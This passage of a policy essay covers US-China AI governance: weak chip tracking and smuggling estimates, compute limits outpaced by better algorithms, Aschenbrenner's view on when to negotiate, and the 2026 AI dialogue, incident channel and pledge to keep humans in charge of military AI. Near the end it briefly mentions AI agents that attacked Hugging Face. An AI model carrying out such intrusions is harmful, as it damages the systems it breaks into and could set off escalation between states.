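Chips aren't tracked well enough today. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ by more than a factor of five, and its central estimate is more than half the computing power that the world's largest site was due to hold in 2026. A country that wanted to cheat could spread chips like these across many small buildings or use a declared data center for secret research, so inspectors would need to know both where the chips were and what they were being used for.

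A limit on computing power would also become less effective over time. If algorithms keep improving by half an order of magnitude a year, a given capability will need only a tenth as many chips after two years. The treaty would have to lower its limit at that rate or restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to observe.

These problems make a lasting freeze on all AI progress look very difficult. A temporary agreement covering only the largest training runs and automated research at the largest sites seems more realistic, especially if the United States and China signed it before either had automated its research. Aschenbrenner points to the failure of climate treaties, which he considers a far easier case. But a climate treaty has to bind nearly every country, while the United States and China together have most of the world's AI computing power.

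Aschenbrenner would rather negotiate after the United States has clearly won, then offer its rivals a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. But a country that has lost can't enforce that promise. China would get better terms and guarantees by bargaining while it could still catch up or do damage, whereas the United States would get better terms by waiting. A leading country that expects to win may therefore let the best time for an agreement pass.

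### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement was much the same but used the term AI (both statements are quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Beijing described the dialogue as an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

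On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reports. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

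That understanding doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks, VOA points out. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. The understanding also doesn't limit the training of new models or the use of AI in research, so it isn't a test of Aschenbrenner's claim about breakout.

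By early December there was no public sign that the dialogue had held a formal session or that the incident channel was working. Military contacts had gone further. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defense officials from the two countries met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had revealed after the September visit, was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami.

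The incident channel could still be useful long before any treaty. If agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. Shared testing methods could help both sides notice danger sooner. They could also reduce how much precautions slow development, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader slowed less by precautions can be just as safe with a shorter lead.
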